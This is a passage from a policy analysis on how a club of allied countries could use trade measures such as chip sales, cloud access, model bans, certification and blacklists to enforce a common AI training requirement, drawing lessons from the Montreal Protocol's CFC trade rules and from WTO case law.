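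In 1997 the parties tried to close the loopholes. They agreed that every member would license imports and exports of the controlled substances, and these licences are now mandatory, according to WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. Under a rule they added in UNEP's *Article 4A*, a member that cannot stop making a substance for its own market after the deadline may export used or recycled supplies of it only for destruction. This gives the member less opportunity to pass off new CFCs as old ones. But the parties rejected a proposal to ban trade with members that failed to set up a licensing system.

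### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Licensing covers only goods that cross a border. The treaty otherwise relies on governments to report their own production, and many were slow to do so. By August 1997, only 43 countries had submitted their figures for 1996. Two decades later, some of what the filed reports implied turned out to be false, which was a more serious problem.

CFC-11 is one of the five original CFCs, and manufacturers used it mainly to make foam. Production for nearly all uses had been illegal everywhere since 2010, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11, but the gas breaks down at a known rate, so scientists can predict how fast its concentration should fall. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* in May 2018 that the decline had slowed by about half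 after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year, or 25 percent. Leaks from old products could not easily explain an increase that large, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

The measurements also gave a rough location. The gap in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north, and air reaching Hawaii suggested eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam makers in several Chinese provinces had told its investigators they were using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the wind, to estimate that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tons a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

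The ban on trade with non-parties did not apply, because China was a party and its factories were probably supplying Chinese foam makers. The Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008–12 level, according to measurements published in 2021. It had taken about six years to discover the problem and roughly one more to find the main source, eastern China, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Rigby and colleagues could not identify where the rest came from, because much of the world has no monitoring station close enough.

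## Designing measures against countries that stay out

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol covered trade with non-parties in CFCs, products containing CFCs (such as refrigerators), and products made using CFCs (such as circuit boards). Allies that wanted to use trade to enforce a common training requirement would need an AI counterpart for each category. The first two counterparts are workable, but the third fails for the same reason it failed for CFCs.

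### Carrying Article 4 over to AI

| In Article 4 | Counterpart in AI | Can officials detect it? | Who pays | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chemical itself | Advanced chips | Fairly well, in large shipments | Chipmakers | Smuggling, older chips |
| The chemical itself | Chip tools | Well | Toolmakers | Foreign tools, spare parts |
| The chemical itself | Cloud computing | Well, if the provider knows its customer | Cloud companies | Front companies, providers outside the club |
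| A product containing it | A model or online service | Well for services, badly for downloads | Users in member countries | Downloads, renamed copies |
| A product made with it | Software or goods produced with a non-compliant model | Hardly at all | Importers and honest exporters | False declarations |

Chips are the closest match to CFCs, because customs officers can inspect shipments of them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, a paper by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge, cites an estimate that the most advanced AI chips are less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. A ban on them would therefore not affect most of the electronics trade, but it would reduce chip suppliers' revenue. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars, and suppliers would lose much of that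 for each cluster they could not equip.

Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile chips, because new generations soon make them obsolete. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is more sceptical, pointing to a fast-growing grey market and to developers who get by with less computing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country limited to its present chips could match today's best models in two years with an eighth of the computing. It would still trail the leaders, but it could build models with today's dangerous abilities.

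Cloud computing is the easiest input to withdraw, since a provider can stop a training run that is already under way. A ban on chipmaking tools would take years to have much effect and would matter only for the few nonmember countries that make chips.

An online service is also fairly easy to block. When Anthropic turned off two models in June 2026, businesses that used them through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time. Even if a foreign developer ignored an order to cut off access, the club's own cloud companies and app stores would have to comply.

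Downloadable models are much harder to control. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that controls then work only at certain chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is hosting companies. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. Most users would therefore have to rent access from a host that a regulator could find. Controls on hosts would be less effective for smaller models, which more users could run on their own hardware.

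The leak matters because these models are no longer far behind. In a joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 an association of American start-ups urged Washington to be stricter with models that a foreign adversary operates than with published weights that an American company runs itself. This distinction makes sense if the worry is spying, but it does not help with a training requirement, because any fault left by careless training stays in the weights no matter who runs them.

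China may close part of this leak itself. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft Chinese rules from October 2026 that would restrict exports of the country's most capable models. The thresholds include 10²⁶ FLOP and two trillion parameters, and Kimi K3 exceeds the second. The rules would restrict downloads, which a club can hardly police, while leaving access through websites and apps unrestricted. A club can police those services itself. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what counts as exporting a model. The rules also could not recall weights that are already online.

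Allies should not restrict products made with a non-compliant model, just as the Montreal Protocol's members decided in 1993 not to restrict products, such as circuit boards, that were made with CFCs but did not contain them. If a Brazilian company uses a non-compliant model to write accounting software and sells the software in Canada, a Canadian official has nothing to measure. The code looks like any other code, and a programmer may have rewritten half of it. The club could ask exporters for declarations, but these would mostly penalize the honest ones.

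Two smaller parts of Article 4 would be easy to adapt to AI. Allies could withhold export credit and insurance from data centers in countries without a training rule. Just as the Protocol exempted recycling equipment, allies could also exempt model testing and monitoring software from their restrictions, since they should want outsiders to have it.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest design for measures of this kind. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking that each country had adopted the common standards and that its regulator could enforce them. In one version, each country would license training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train large models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centers would have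 to turn away unlicensed developers.

Members would write the penalties into national law. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop exporting chips to those countries. National regulators would inspect domestic companies, partly because governments would not trust an international body with their developers' secrets. A small country could ask the organisation to inspect its companies instead.

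The proposal's best idea, which is optional, is to require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. A member that kept trading with outsiders could then lose its certificate. As the fourth section explained, members may not want to carry out a threat that costs them sales. Under this rule they would carry it out by default, and a government would need political effort to avoid doing so. Trager and colleagues admit that if a key market left, others might follow until the arrangement unravelled. It is also hard to imagine the smaller members taking a certificate away from the United States.

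The import ban is the weak part because it covers goods made with AI as well as AI itself. The training threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is also out of date, at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's.

### Withholding chips

Belfield relies on a single penalty, which is denying countries advanced AI chips. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell these chips only to countries that met safeguards set by an international agency, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts sales of nuclear material. This is meant to prevent "compute havens", where lax oversight would attract developers as low taxes attract companies to tax havens.

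The agreement would grow in four phases. Members would first give each chip an identity number and record its owners, using reports from as few as six companies. They would then make each holder responsible for missing chips, and check by random audit. Next, they would require security features in the chips, such as one that lets an official send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply. A chip moved from Europe to China would take noticeably longer to answer a European server. Members would wait until the last phase to deny chips to countries that failed the safeguards.

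Another feature would limit how fast chips can exchange data. Members could sell such chips to outsiders, who could run finished models on them but not easily link thousands of them for a frontier training run. This penalty is attractive for a training requirement because it would take away a careless developer's means to train while letting a hospital in a non-member country keep its AI tools.

Belfield expects objections about smuggling and about the unfairness of dividing countries into those that may have the chips and those that may not. He replies that American controls already create both problems, and that his agreement would at least give excluded countries a way back in. However, the agreement would take a long time. The nuclear agency he uses as a model had existed for thirteen years before its members agreed on standard inspections. The penalty also works only on countries that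 import chips, which leaves out the largest producer.

### What aviation ratings and financial blacklists achieve

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, rates foreign regulators against the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023, after reforming its aviation law. India was downgraded in January 2014 and regained its top rating about 14 months later. These cases suggest that the downgrades pushed both governments to act, though both also had their own reasons to prevent crashes.

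Trager and colleagues report that worldwide aircraft accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose enormously. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because aircraft also became far better built over those 75 years.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes a black list and a grey list of countries with weak controls. According to Trager and colleagues, 76 percent of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, although it is hard to tell whether money laundering declined.

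The evidence on the lists themselves is better. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listing made countries more likely to outlaw the financing of terrorism, and that banks moved business away from listed countries. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Banks impose this heavy penalty on grey-listed countries in response to the risk, without an order from the FATF.

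An AI list might work similarly if insurers and cloud companies treated a listed country's developers as risky customers. Members would lose little by listing a country, which makes the threat more credible. But banks are wary of listed countries after decades of fines, and no cloud company has yet been fined for hosting a badly supervised training run. The FATF has also never listed the United States, so allies should not expect a list to solve their largest problem.

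### Testing the measures under trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which covers goods, requires members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to treat one another's products equally (Article I) and to treat imports no worse than domestic products (Article III). Article XI forbids most bans and quotas on imports and exports. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside the club would, on its face, break Articles I and XI, so the club would need an exception.

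Article XX allows measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. Trager and colleagues list what WTO judges weigh: how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a milder alternative is reasonably available. They think that controls based on international standards would probably pass if they were effective. That condition is hard to meet here, because a ban contributes less to safety if people can evade it through downloads. Banning one careless developer is also a milder alternative to banning its whole country.

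Article XXI lets a government take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. The United States has long argued that this leaves the judgment entirely to the government concerned. But the article also lists the circumstances in which a government may act, such as war or another emergency in international relations. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel decided that it could check whether such an emergency existed. Canada, for example, would struggle to show that there was an emergency in its relations with Brazil.

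A model offered online is probably a service, so the General Agreement on Trade in Services would apply. Its rule on equal treatment of foreign countries is broad, but a government must grant market access only in sectors where it has promised to. The exceptions resemble GATT's. In 2005 the United States lost a case over its ban on online betting, partly because it could not show that the ban applied to American companies that took bets on horse races. Allies would risk losing for the same reason if they required a test of foreign developers but not of their own.

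A training requirement is awkward for trade law because it concerns how developers make a model. Two models might behave identically even if only one developer supervised the training. The leading precedent is the Shrimp-Turtle case. A 1989 American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the United States had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1998 its highest court, the Appellate Body, accepted that a country could in principle restrict shrimp imports because of how the shrimp were caught, but it ruled against the way American officials had applied the law.

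The United States insisted on essentially the American method instead of accepting others that protected turtles equally well. It also refused shrimp from boats that used the right equipment because the boats came from uncertified countries. It gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months. It negotiated seriously with some governments but not with those that complained, and it rejected applications without a hearing or written reasons. The United States later corrected these faults, and Malaysia complained again but lost in 2001.

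A club that followed this ruling would accept any oversight that worked as well as its own, set fair deadlines, and hear an applicant before refusing it. It would still face a harder test than the United States did, because the turtle law relied on the exception for natural resources, which does not require a measure to be "necessary".

Membership rules also matter because WTO law favours technical rules for goods when those rules follow international standards. In a 2012 case about dolphin-safe tuna, the Appellate Body declined to treat a standard as international because countries could join the body behind it only by invitation. An AI training standard from a similarly closed group would have the same problem.

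Losing a WTO case might have few immediate consequences. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a losing government can often block a ruling by appealing. China challenged American chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, and the United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. Still, some of the allies want other countries to obey trade law, so they may have reason to avoid losing a case.

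### An exemption for those who comply anyway

An AI club could copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that comply with its rules, and offer it to individual developers as well as to countries. This would answer the objection raised in the WTO's shrimp-turtle case, where the United States barred shrimp from boats that used turtle-safe methods because their countries were not certified.

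A non-member country might have two frontier developers, one that would let allied testers examine its unfinished models and one that refuses. If the club bans both, the first developer gains nothing by cooperating. If the club exempts the first, that developer keeps its customers and its chips, and members get the oversight they wanted from it. However, the country's government then feels less pressure to join, because its most cooperative company no longer lobbies for membership.

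That would usually be a good trade for the club, since its purpose is careful training rather than a large membership.

 

However, the exemption depends on foreign testers having access to data centers in the non-member country. If that country's government forbids them to enter, the developer has no way to qualify.

### A club that includes the United States

In this hypothetical case, the club consists of the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. A developer in a non-member country plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It owns 20,000 advanced chips and wants to buy 30,000 more. At the rate assumed in the eighth section, the run would take just under four months on all 50,000 chips.

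The club first offers the developer the exemption. If the developer refuses, members stop selling it chips and their cloud companies refuse to host the run. With the 20,000 chips it already has, the run would take about nine and a half months. Refusing would therefore delay it by more than five months, compared with six weeks for oversight in the third section's example. The developer would also lose its customers in member countries, so a sensible developer would accept the tests.

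The threat of withholding chips is much weaker against China, because the United States already withholds most of the best ones for other reasons. The club would have to offer to ease those restrictions instead, and China would have to believe that the United States would follow through. A natural place to start would be the sales of certain chips that the United States has allowed since January 2026, because they already come with conditions.

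A determined outsider might catch up anyway. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats this as the most representative reason for a member to withdraw from a stricter kind of agreement, a cap on training compute. He recommends four months' notice because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center. Under a training requirement, members could take a milder step than withdrawing, which is to shorten the waiting times but keep the tests.

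### A club without the United States

If the club consisted of Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU, and an American developer refused to let anyone test its unfinished models, the members could not threaten its chip supply. They would have to restrict its models, which their own banks, hospitals and security agencies use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models.

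Access to the members' customers is still valuable to a developer. Oversight of a $1 billion run cost about $108 million in the earlier example, so oversight of three such runs a year would cost $324 million. If a ban would cost the developer $3 billion a year in profit (an invented figure), it should comply if it thinks the chance of a ban is above 11 percent. But the developer may reasonably think the chance is lower, because a ban would hurt the members so much.

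The American government could also go beyond its September request about British testers and forbid companies to admit any foreign examiners. It could also divide the club. Two weeks after the June directive, it let certain trusted partners use the more specialised of the two models again, and it could offer similar favours to any member that dropped the requirement.

Members could prepare a fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country could run open-weight models for its government and critical services on its own machines for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. But many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and a club that banned American models for poor oversight would struggle to justify replacing them with models whose training it had overseen even less. Models from Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral would be more consistent choices, if they were good enough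 for the work.

Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States could deny it GPS, and the same reasoning may lead allies to pay for their own models. Building them would take years, and in the meantime a club without the United States should avoid sudden bans. It could begin with government contracts and apply the requirement only to new models, so that nobody loses a tool they already use. It could then fine developers a share of their turnover, as the EU already can under the AI Act. Members could threaten a fine of 3 percent and carry it out without doing themselves serious harm.

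### Retaliation, rival blocs and poorer countries

Outsiders may retaliate. When the United States tightened its rules on rented computing power in November 2026, China accused it of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to take "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China has strong means of retaliating, including export controls on technology for processing rare earths and making batteries. Members could agree beforehand to share the losses of any country China singled out. A narrow measure also gives outsiders less to retaliate against, which is another reason to leave out goods made with AI.

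Exclusion may also push countries toward a rival supplier. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that countries that fear losing American AI will probably turn to Chinese products, and CEPA claims that European and Asian customers are already looking elsewhere. Both are commentaries, and neither measures how many customers have left. The concern is still sound, because a country that moved to Chinese chips and models would be beyond the club's reach. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that countries can regulate it better at home. Members would do that under a common requirement, however they treated outsiders.

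Predictable rules would reduce the fear of a sudden cut-off. The June directive came without notice or published criteria, and at first made no exceptions for allies. A club could publish its criteria, give a year's warning, and restore trade automatically once a country or developer complied.

China's complaint about "closed, exclusive groupings", mentioned in the eighth section, would be fair if no Chinese developer could ever qualify. The best reply is open accession, under which any country that met the written conditions could join and members could not reject it for unrelated reasons. The United States might find this hard to accept. If it insisted on excluding China no matter what China did, the measure would be a tool of rivalry, and other outsiders would have good reason to distrust it.

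Poorer countries have the strongest complaint, because they had little part in creating the danger and could lose access to chips and services. Most of them should find it easy to comply. A country with no data center large enough for a frontier run needs only a law that would apply if someone built one, and the club could certify the country on that basis. Countries that attract large data centers could have several more years to set up a regulator, but oversight should apply from the first large run, because a delay would give developers a reason to move there.

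Money would help with the rest. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a national capacity to test models at tens of millions of dollars a year, a lot for a small government. Shared inspectors would cost less. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, the aviation agency brought in experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train the country's officials. A fund for AI could pay for similar visits.
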